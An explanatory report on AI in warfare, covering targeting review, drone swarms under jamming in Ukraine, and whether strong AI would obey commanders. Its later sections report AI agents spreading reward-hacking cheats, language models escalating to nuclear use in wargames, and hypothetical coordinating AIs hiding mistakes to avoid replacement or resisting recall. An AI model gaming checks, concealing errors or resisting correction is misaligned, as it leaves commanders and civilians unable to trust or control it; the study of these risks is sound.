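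Strong AI could improve this trade-off. A separate system could search the archive for evidence against each target and show the officer the report about the children within seconds. If it caught 80 of the 100 wrong proposals, and officers caught half of the rest, 10 wrong attacks would remain instead of 50. This works only if the checking system makes different mistakes from the one proposing targets. If both rely on the same old entry, or are copies of one model, the second can repeat the first one's mistake, and the matching results will make an officer more confident in a wrong target.

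Careful approval also doesn't limit how many lawful targets an army attacks. Shereshevsky and the law scholar Yuval Shany think this is the deeper problem. The law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but doesn't require an army to attack every lawful target, and armies have often held back because they lacked the staff to find more targets. Shereshevsky compares a human team that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. The team has more than three and a half days per target, while the AI's output leaves about 29 minutes per target even if people review it around the clock. People are then asked to approve attacks that nobody would previously have had time to plan.

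Shereshevsky suggests permitting AI-assisted strikes only against high-value targets, or presuming them illegal if they would harm more than a fixed number of civilians. Commanders would resist both, and an enemy might respond by moving closer to civilians. He leaves open whether a determined army without such software would do much less damage. Such an army might keep bombing as much as its staff could manage, with worse information.

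### When approval becomes delegation

Even when every strike has a person's name on it, who decided depends on whether the reviewers treat wrong proposals differently from right ones. Let c be the share of wrong proposals they refuse and f the share of right proposals they refuse. In the illustration, c is 0.5 and f is 0.05, so reviewers refuse 95 proposals and stop half of the wrong attacks.

Tired reviewers might instead refuse one proposal in ten more or less at random, so that c and f are both 0.1. They refuse 100 proposals, which looks slightly stricter in the records than the previous reviewers, but they let through 90 of the 100 wrong ones. Their refusals reduce the number of attacks, but a wrong target is still as likely to get through as a right one. An army that counted only refusals would think these reviewers were doing well, but testing them with planted targets would show that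 they weren't.

Once c is no higher than f, the army has delegated the choice of targets in practice. The software picks them within the commander's limits on what score to accept, how many civilian deaths to allow and how many proposals to process in a day. This is much the same as releasing an autonomous weapon into a valley, except that a junior officer has approved each attack and can be blamed for it.

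Commanders may drift into this arrangement without ever choosing it. A headquarters only has to raise the daily number of targets a few times without adding reviewers, and each increase will look like better staff work. Leaders can also keep their promise that humans make the final decision, which they would break by openly delegating it. This is most likely to happen in a long war when the army is running out of prepared targets.

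Approval can still be a decision, because software that speeds up planning doesn't force anyone to speed up review. Even with 5,000 proposals a day, 313 people working eight hours each could spend half an hour on every one, and that is a small headquarters for a major war. Finding those people would be easier for commanders than letting them see the original evidence and delay an attack that a general wants.

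## Can a central AI hold a network together under jamming and attack?

Human approval has no effect unless it reaches the drone, and a central AI also needs working links to receive reports and send tasks. An enemy will jam those links and try to destroy or deceive the AI. How much damage this does depends on how long the drones can operate without help, which also limits how many drones one person can supervise.

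### How many drones one person can supervise

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, a 2003 paper by the computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich, proposed a formula for "fan-out", the number of robots one person can operate at once. The formula uses neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot works well enough by itself, and interaction time (IT), which is how long a person then has to spend on it.

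number of machines = NT/IT + 1

If a drone flies well on its own for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can use those 90 seconds to help three other drones. One person can therefore run 90/30 + 1 = 4 drones. If better software lets each drone fly well on its own for 570 seconds, one person can run 570/30 + 1 = 20.

In practice, interaction time grows with the number of drones, because the operator has to find the one that needs help and work out what it has been doing. Olsen and Goodrich thought catching up was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. If each extra drone adds two seconds to every interaction, the operator who should manage 20 can manage only about 12. Distrust lowers the number further, since a nervous operator interrupts drones that are doing fine. The formula also uses averages, and drones in combat won't need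 help at regular intervals. If 20 of them need help at once and each takes 30 seconds, the last one waits nine and a half minutes.

In early simulated searches that Olsen and Wood ran to test the formula, the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives a range of eight to twelve robots from earlier work, and notes that an operator can run many more if one order covers several machines.

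DARPA tried this in its OFFSET programme, which sent swarms of small robots into mock towns at US military training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) found that one commander could carry out missions with 100 air and ground robots. The commander picked "plays", like a quarterback in American football. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes a play that sends five drones to film the four sides and roof of a building. If a 30-second order directs five drones, each drone needs only six seconds of attention, and the formula gives 96 drones instead of 20.

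The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, though only for a few minutes at a time, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*. Drones blocked each other's routes above the crowded launch area and had to hover, draining their batteries, until they found a way through. They were also searching for printed tags rather than real bombs, documents and people. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can control, doesn't measure how many attacks a person can approve, since five different targets still take five decisions.

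### Three ways to organise a swarm

A central computer that collects every report and assigns every drone its task can find plans that no drone could find alone. When links are slow, it uses old positions and may send a drone that is no longer the nearest. When jamming cuts a drone off, the computer can't determine whether the drone is still working, so it may send a second one to the same place or leave a gap. If a missile destroys the computer, all the drones immediately stop receiving tasks unless they can reach a backup with recent data. False data could do as much harm, since a fake report of an armoured column might draw away the whole force. But a computer that receives every report also has the best chance of detecting that no other sensor has seen the column.

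Drones can instead divide the work among themselves. Each one broadcasts how long it would need to reach a task, and the one that can get there soonest takes it. The enemy then has no central controller to destroy. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) relayed battlefield reports of Ukrainian drones coordinating an attack this way. However, slow links delay agreement, and messages multiply as the swarm grows, because ten drones form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If jamming splits the swarm in two, each half may treat the other as lost and take over its tasks.

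A captured drone, or a transmitter imitating one, could claim to be closest to every task and then do nothing. In 1980 the computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that, without unforgeable signatures on their messages, members of a group can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of them are faulty. A swarm of ten could therefore tolerate three bad drones. But the swarm can still agree on something false. If all ten cameras mistake a plywood launcher for a real one, the drones will agree to attack it.

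The OFFSET team that Brown and Adams describe used a central dispatcher to assign each task to the nearest suitable vehicle, which then worked out its own route. Buildings and trees could block the radio, so the team had to design for vehicles that lost contact. A drone in such a system can finish its task when the link fails and collect a new one when the link returns. Slow links do less harm because the drone doesn't wait for instructions at each step. If the enemy destroys the dispatcher, drones continue the tasks they have, but the central plan goes steadily out of date until a backup takes over.

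Corrupted data still produces bad tasks under this arrangement. A drone that finds the north road empty can correct the plan only if it is programmed to report this and its radio works. People can catch some errors too. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that entered a contest for robots exploring underground and planned for very little human involvement. At the first event, the team's supervisor noticed that robots sometimes misreported an object's type or location. The team then added ways for the supervisor to step in.

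A central plan with local freedom suits a coordinating AI best, because most of the plan's instructions can still get through a bad link. An order to watch the north bridge until four in the morning fits into about 100 bytes and stays useful for hours. An officer needs a recent picture to approve an attack. Over a badly jammed link that carries 10,000 bits a second, the order takes less than a tenth of a second to send, while a 50-kilobyte photograph takes 40 seconds. A lorry at 60 kilometres an hour would cover nearly 700 metres in that time. Jamming can therefore stop people from approving attacks while the AI can still coordinate the force.

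### When a drone loses contact

Someone has to decide before launch what a drone will do if it loses contact. It can return, wait for the link to recover, or act on authority it received earlier. A reconnaissance drone can usually return and try again. Small drones can't wait long, since those in OFFSET could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery. An attack drone built for a one-way trip may not have the range to return, in which case the army either wastes it or lets it attack.

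When a drone loses its link and attacks on authority it was given earlier, the commander has delegated the lethal decision only if nobody had already picked the target. Suppose an army promises that a person will always decide, then launches 100 attack drones and loses contact with 40 before anyone has picked their targets. It must give up those 40 attacks to keep its promise. Keeping the promise therefore depends on communications as much as on the commander's intentions. An outsider who wants to know whether an army has delegated the decision should ask how it programs its drones to behave when the link fails.

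With better networks, an army faces this choice less often. After Russia lost access to the satellite internet service Starlink, it relied more on mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals, according to the Australian policy site The Strategist. If a message must pass through five relays and each works 90 percent of the time, the message gets through 59 percent of the time. A second, independent route raises that to 83 percent. But a powerful jammer would affect both routes at once, so the real improvement would be smaller.

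### Jamming and cables in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia have both spent years trying to keep drones useful under jamming. Many of their attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. Jamming can cut that video before the drone reaches its target. Both sides therefore worked on machine vision, so that once a pilot marks a target, the drone can keep steering towards it after the link fails.

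This only helps a drone that gets close enough for its pilot to see a target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) cites the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who complained that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line instead of near the targets. Pilots then struggled to stay connected from launch, before they had a target to mark. Such jamming creates demand for drones that can find targets by themselves.

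Fibre-optic cable removed much of the demand for autonomy at short range. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so radio jamming doesn't affect it. Wire-guided weapons are decades old, and the institute doesn't consider these drones sophisticated, but Russia used them effectively from mid-2024 and Ukraine raced to catch up. The pilot can change their mind until the last moment, so these drones are the best available example of an army getting around jamming without delegating any decisions.

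A drone controlled by cable can fly only as far as the cable reaches. The institute's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025) mentions footage that reportedly showed a cable 50 kilometres long. Ukraine now attacks supply lines more than 100 kilometres behind the front, where an army has to depend on radio, satellites or the drone's own software. Pilots have also become prime targets, so an army may want drones that need no pilot even where the links are good.

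### Who picks the target

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Drones with machine vision still needed an operator to identify the target, and they often performed badly even then. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years still called it "raw" in May 2025. It had trouble with moving targets, and FPV cameras couldn't recognise anything from 500 metres away.

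In one important exception the institute recorded, Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day, in test groups of two to six, that detected and selected targets without needing an operator to authorise the strike. Ukraine had also tested a large drone that carried two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres and, according to its government, could find and strike targets autonomously. The institute considered it unclear how autonomous and effective such carrier drones really were.

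Its judgment about scale was soon out of date. AI guidance for the last part of an attack spread widely on Ukrainian FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range drones in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art. A Ukrainian quoted by Radio Svoboda's Kuzakov and Martyshchenko says AI can now mark a target from a kilometre away that the pilot may not see. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), a defence source confirms that Ukraine used that many Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day. Hornets have a range of over 200 kilometres.

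People still chose most of the targets. The Hornet's tracking system can detect and engage targets autonomously, but The Strategist describes Hornets as locking on at the end of a flight. According to the ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), drones navigate without satellite navigation signals by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images, then switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reported in August that both armies had used machine vision at scale only for that final stage, after an operator had chosen the target.

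The best-documented attack in which a drone chose more than that took place on 6 July 2026, when Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One hit a wall and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that a person had programmed this drone to fly to the station and choose its own exact target there, most likely the propane tanks. It had no antenna, so nobody could have stopped it.

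Most of this account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who examined the code and terrain pictures in the drone's unencrypted computer. New York Times reporters saw two similar drones from the city and photographed the minicomputers inside, which Nvidia confirmed it had made. The missing antennas are strong evidence that no pilot was steering. But a person chose the petrol station, and the software only had to choose among the objects there. The operator therefore delegated much less than one who releases a drone to hunt for people across a district.

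These minicomputers cost a few hundred dollars. They can recognise a propane tank, but they can't run anything like the leading AI models, which need far larger machines. So a strong AI that coordinates a whole force will probably run behind the front, at least for now. When jamming cuts the link, the drone loses contact with both the officer and the strong AI, and a much cruder program on board has to decide what to attack. Trusting the central AI gives a commander no reason to trust that program.

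A Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, has described a much broader delegation. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports the claim that ten drones cut their links, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said of a drone in this mode, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The government hasn't confirmed the test, and his company hasn't repeated it. The drones sent back no video, so someone would have had to find out another way whom they killed. If the story is true, the drones chose whom to kill within an area the commander had picked.

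Ukraine officially says it fields no system that selects and engages targets without human involvement. Small Wars Journal adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's description of autonomous final approaches. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-held Crimea. An army can test such weapons without fielding them, but people in the test area are exposed to them either way.

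Russia has kept developing these weapons. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. This doesn't establish that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. So far, jamming has led both armies to widely automate the final stage of attacks and to experiment with letting drones choose targets.

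### Delta and attacks on the network

Ukraine has gone further in sharing information. Its Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, sensors and reconnaissance units, and shares them with every branch and level of command. According to the Institute for the Study of War, drone crews use one part to plan missions and avoid hitting their own side. Another part, Vezha, collects their video, and an AI called Avengers searches it for targets. Delta can then pass a target to a unit that can strike it.

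A drone crew can thus attack a vehicle that another unit found. Delta does some of what a central coordinating AI would do, but it leaves the flying and most of the planning to people. A speaker quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credits some of Ukraine's recent success to better use of drones, but much more to better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery. The Institute for the Study of War has also praised Ukrainian commanders for combining longer-range strikes with short-range drones to support their troops. Neither source shows how much Delta contributed, but both suggest that an army can gain more from coordination than from removing the pilot.

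That makes the network a valuable target. Delta is cloud-based, so a missile strike on one headquarters needn't disable it, but an attacker can get in through its users. In December 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency team warned that someone was sending Delta users messages from a hijacked defence ministry email account. The messages urged them to install a security update that was really software for stealing their data. A spy with a working password could see where Ukrainian units were. A spy who could also edit the map could mark a Ukrainian position as Russian, which might lead another Ukrainian unit to attack it.

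An army can limit what each account may see or change, and require a second source before the system passes on a target. The second source also has to be one the attacker can't reach. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, describes OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit that gathers video from over 15,000 front-line drone crews, which is useful for training AI to recognise targets. If an enemy altered the videos without anyone noticing, the central AI and the drones could both learn the same mistake.

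If Delta fails for a day, crews lose the wider picture, but they can still fly their drones and call each other by radio. An army whose AI assigns every drone and every load of shells would be in more trouble, especially if it had cut the staff who used to do that work. It would need to keep some of those staff and have them run exercises with the AI switched off. Planners will find that expense easy to cut once the AI has worked well for years.

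## Would strong AI do what its commander intended?

A commander with working communications knows that an order has reached the AI, but not that the AI will do what the commander intended. It might misjudge the situation, follow the order literally but miss its purpose, or pursue its own aims. These failures look different in a single weapon than in an AI that runs the whole force.

Suppose the order is to stop enemy supplies from crossing a river. An autonomous weapon might mistake a bus full of evacuees for a troop carrier and attack it. If a central coordinating AI makes the same mistake, it marks the bus as a troop carrier on every unit's map, so an officer who asks a neighbouring unit for a second opinion gets the same wrong answer.

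An AI can also identify everything correctly and still fail. A weapon could stop the supplies by destroying the only bridge, which the commander's own troops need in the morning. If the staff judge a coordinating AI by how many crossings it reports, it could report none by sending the drones that film the bridge elsewhere.

An AI can have aims of its own without anything like hatred or ambition. If training has rewarded a model for finishing tasks, it might treat a recall order as an obstacle. People would soon notice a weapon that kept attacking after its recall, but a coordinating AI could hide its mistakes to avoid being replaced, and the staff would struggle to notice because it also decides which reports they see.

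All of these failures are worse when every unit uses the same model. Suppose 200 patrols each come across a tractor towing a water tank that looks a bit like a rocket launcher. If 200 lieutenants each have an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking the tank for a launcher, about ten will attack. If 200 copies of one model see much the same picture, and the model has a 5 percent chance of making that mistake, usually none will attack, but one time in twenty they all will. The average is ten attacks in both cases, but an army can recover more easily from ten such mistakes than from 200 at once.

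### Nuclear crises played by language models

Researchers have studied the military judgment of language models mostly through wargames. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) had five models run simulated countries and found that all of them tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with human experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether they were asked to simulate a discussion among the players or just to give the decision.

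Those models are now obsolete. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, though these are already behind the best models. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

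In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

The effect of deadlines matters most for commanders. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and never beat another model. In games with one, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its matches. Two of those games ended in all-out nuclear war. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen an extreme move short of total war, and Payne's simulation replaced it with a more violent one, as it sometimes did to represent accidents. Gemini deliberately chose total war once.

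Other models also failed to predict the change in GPT-5.2. In one game, Claude was close to beating GPT-5.2 with one turn left, and wrote that its opponent's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear strike and won.

Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The set-up also encouraged aggression, because one of the two leaders had a risk-tolerant style and some scenarios presented the opportunity as one that might not come again. A model that takes reckless actions when assigned a reckless leader is arguably following its instructions. No people played the same games, so it is unclear how much more restrained they would have been.

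The games are therefore weak evidence that an AI would start a war against its commander's wishes, but better evidence that a model's aggression depends on how people describe the problem. A staff officer who adds "we must settle this by 0600" to a request could unintentionally make a coordinating AI's plans much more violent. An army that tests an AI on unhurried problems also learns little about how it will behave when it has only seconds to act, which is when commanders have the strongest reason to delegate.

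### Cheating that spreads between agents

Software tasks test more directly whether models follow orders. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified. An agent could still get full marks by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it expected.

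Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents could see a record of their teammates' work that included a cheat marked "accepted", 94 percent cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4 percent did.

These agents broke an explicit written rule to satisfy an automatic check, rather than taking an order too literally. Telling agents in a single sentence that the system accepted code if it passed the tests had a large effect. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record did. So a commander can't fix the problem just by writing clearer orders, because a model may also infer what its superiors will tolerate from what the system rewards. Soldiers do this too, for example when they fill in readiness reports.

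Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept the share to 12 percent, but late warnings worked badly. After a warning about a cheat that the system had already accepted, 82 percent of agents still cheated, compared with 20 percent when the cheat carried no label.

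A central coordinating AI might consist of hundreds of such agents, perhaps one for each sector of the front. If the system accepts any damage report with every box filled in, one agent could enter "destroyed" without looking at the pictures, and other agents could copy the method. The commander's map would then show many targets as destroyed even though nobody had checked them.

That example goes well beyond the evidence. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The cheating also didn't always last. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

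One model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted completely and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so an army can't trust a model just because of who made it. Models also often suspect that a task is a test, which makes good behaviour in tests a weaker reason to trust them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases.

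### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes Claude, doesn't think its models are reliable enough to choose whom to kill. The US military was already using Claude on classified networks for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, but Anthropic's contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and in late February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree.

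The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a day early. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he called partly autonomous weapons vital and said that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that current models would put soldiers and civilians at risk, and that the necessary safeguards didn't exist yet. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but it hadn't accepted.

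This objection would weaken as models improved. It also left many military uses open. Amodei was willing to let Claude help plan operations, so his terms were compatible with AI coordinating the force while people decide whom to attack.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems on national security grounds. Amodei had written that the government had never applied the label to an American company.

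The Pentagon's reasons also concerned reliability. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a memorandum in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, noted that Anthropic could change the model and its safeguards, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and said it had no remote "kill switch".

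Both sides feared an AI that wouldn't do what a commander intended. Anthropic feared that it would attack the wrong people, and the Pentagon feared that it would stop mid-operation because of somebody else's rules. The Pentagon's fear is reasonable even if Anthropic is entirely honest, because a company's training builds limits into a model, and an officer may discover them only when the model refuses. But making the supplier drop its limits doesn't reduce the risk that the model will misidentify people.

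The courts have split. Hegseth had labeled Anthropic under two different laws, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of the labels. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she called the government's record of its reasons "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, replied for a pro-Trump think tank that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

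An appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The majority considered Anthropic's lack of a kill switch irrelevant because the company shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress hadn't meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

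On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The second label was therefore still in force at the start of December.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons as a red line, but the contract is looser. It permits all lawful purposes, and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so this clause by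 itself rules out very little.

OpenAI puts more weight on how it supplies the models. They run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field, and OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. OpenAI also runs its own safety software, and its security-cleared staff stay involved.

That is true of a drone that has lost its link. But while the link works, a model in a data centre could pick a target and send the coordinates to a drone with a very simple autopilot. OpenAI's safety software and staff would have to notice this and stop it, and they might well do so. If they did, the Pentagon would have a supplier whose software could interrupt an operation, a risk much like the one it feared from Anthropic. OpenAI accepted the "lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic refused, but it kept a good deal of practical control.

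### Doubts inside the laboratories

Six months later, OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after deciding that the model wasn't fit for ordinary customers (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people want. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised.

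The tests found a fault and the company acted on it, which can be taken as good news. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But a commander would notice that the fault was exceeding authorised tasks. An AI that does this in an office may delete the wrong files, but in a headquarters it may move a battery or widen a search area. The case also shows that a newer and more capable model isn't always more obedient.

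In November, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff expected to fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training. These are employees' opinions about unreleased models, and the tests did not involve weapons. But armies will eventually want models at least this strong, and many of the people who know these models best are worried about controlling them.

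### Soldiers also misjudge, panic and disobey

Supporters of military AI reply that commanders have never had perfectly obedient subordinates. The best-known version of this argument is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), that robots don't have to obey the law of war perfectly, only break it less often than soldiers do. He cited a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

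A robot doesn't want revenge for a dead friend, and it doesn't have to shoot first to save itself. Arkin also thought it could avoid a mistake people make under stress, ignoring evidence that contradicts what they expect, and he gave the crew of the Vincennes as an example. He proposed adding an "ethical governor", a separate program that would check each attack against written rules and block any that broke them. He has also supported a moratorium on such weapons until they can meet his standard.

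The governor is a good idea for strong AI because it doesn't depend on the model behaving as intended. An army could use one to block any attack order that a coordinating AI issued without an officer's approval. But a governor checks only the description of the target it receives, so if the model has labelled a hospital as a barracks, it will allow the attack.

Arkin's point about emotion is less convincing for language models than for the robots he had in mind. Models learn from human writing, and in Payne's games they justified escalation by citing their reputation and the risk of looking weak. A deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour about as much as panic might have, although the model didn't feel panic. Fear can also restrain people. Payne suggests that it held back Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models may use nuclear weapons more readily because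 they lack it.

Models keep improving, and Claude Opus 5.5's perfect record in Vaid's experiments is a sign of that, but the improvement isn't steady. After seeing one cheat accepted, 86 percent of agents using the old GPT-4.1 cheated, compared with 58 and 96 percent for two versions of the much newer GPT-5.6.

Comparing AI with soldiers is the right way to judge misidentification, because testers can count the errors each makes. The comparison works less well for hidden aims. Soldiers have them too, but armies have had thousands of years to learn what soldiers want, which is usually to survive, look after their friends and go home. Nobody has comparable experience with strong AI.

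### Grounds for trust

A commander could reasonably trust an AI's judgment after enough hard tests, but the number needed is large. If an AI makes no errors in n independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/n. To show with that confidence that it attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 times, they need about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

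By this measure, 84 correct responses out of 84 rule out only error rates above about 3.5 percent. But most of Vaid's experiments used 14 problems, with six attempts at each. If a model always handles the same problem the same way, the 84 attempts amount to only 14 independent tests, and the true error rate could be as high as 19 percent. An army therefore needs to test the AI in thousands of different situations, including the bad weather, decoys and deadlines it will meet in war.

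Testing whether an AI serves the purpose of an order requires flawed orders. Testers could tell it to hold a bridge that the enemy has already destroyed, reward it for a number that is easy to fake, or show it that another agent cheated and had its work accepted. They would count how often it asked a question or reported the problem instead of producing a result that looked right.

The army could also run the AI beside a real headquarters for several months, recording its proposals without carrying them out. The incoming reports would be real, so they would give the model fewer signs that it was being tested, although it might detect that nobody followed its advice. Officers could compare its proposals with their own actions and the results. They would have to repeat much of this testing for each new version of the model.

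No amount of good behaviour would rule out hidden aims, because an AI with hidden aims would have a reason to behave well until it had more authority. A commander's confidence would therefore have to come mainly from limits the AI can't change, such as a governor on separate hardware, and from sensors that report directly to people rather than through the AI.

If a coordinating AI needs approval before each attack, its requests also give the army daily evidence of whether it interprets orders as intended. Whenever an officer refuses a request because it doesn't fit the purpose of the order, the army can study how the AI misinterpreted that order.

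## What governments permit and what they are building

An officer can refuse a coordinating AI's request only if the AI needs approval to act. Officials well above that officer decide when approval is required and which machines to buy. Their rules and budgets are evidence of what institutions have chosen, which may differ from what individual officers say in surveys. Budgets are often better evidence than rules, since a government can publish a reassuring rule without spending anything.

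### Which weapons need senior review

Directive 3000.09 mainly controls how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new autonomous weapon both before formal development and before fielding. At the first review, officials check the design against the directive's standards and ask whether it accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target. At the second, officials have test results to consider.

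Many systems don't need this review. The table applies the 2023 text to some examples.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that homes in on a truck an operator has chosen | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| A supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | No | It defends people against urgent attacks by objects |
| The same gun, set to choose and shoot people approaching the base | Yes | The defensive exemption covers only equipment as targets |
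| A drone that searches a valley and attacks any rocket launcher it finds | Yes | It chooses its own targets on an attack mission |
| Software that proposes targets to an officer | Probably not | The directive doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons |

Commanders have been most willing to delegate when time is short and the targets have nobody aboard, and the defensive exemption matches those conditions. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision extended the exemption to supervised weapons that protect unmanned vehicles, so a weapon defending a drone boat doesn't need a senior review, even though no sailor's life is at stake.

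An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change enough to fall outside the original approval. Frequently updated AI models could require many reviews, but officials could avoid most of them by writing a broad approval at the start.

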